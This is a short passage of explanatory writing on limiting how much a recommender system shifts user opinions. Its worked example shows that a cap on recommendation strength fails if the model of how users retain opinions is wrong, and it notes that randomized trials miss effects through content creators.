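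A person who discovers jazz through a recommender has also changed preferences, so someone has to decide which changes are unwanted. The guarantee also depends on an accurate user model. In the earlier opinion example, a user keeps 80% of yesterday's opinion and recommended posts add 0.15 times their strength r, so the long-run shift is 0.15r/(1 − 0.8) = 0.75r. To limit the shift to 0.15, the operator caps r at 0.2. If the user really keeps 90% of yesterday's opinion, the shift can reach 0.15 × 0.2/(1 − 0.9) = 0.3, twice the limit, even though r never exceeded the cap.

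A platform could check its user model by running a randomized trial and comparing the predicted shifts in users with the actual ones. But a trial on scattered users would leave out creators, whose new posts could shift users in ways the model could not have learned from the old data.
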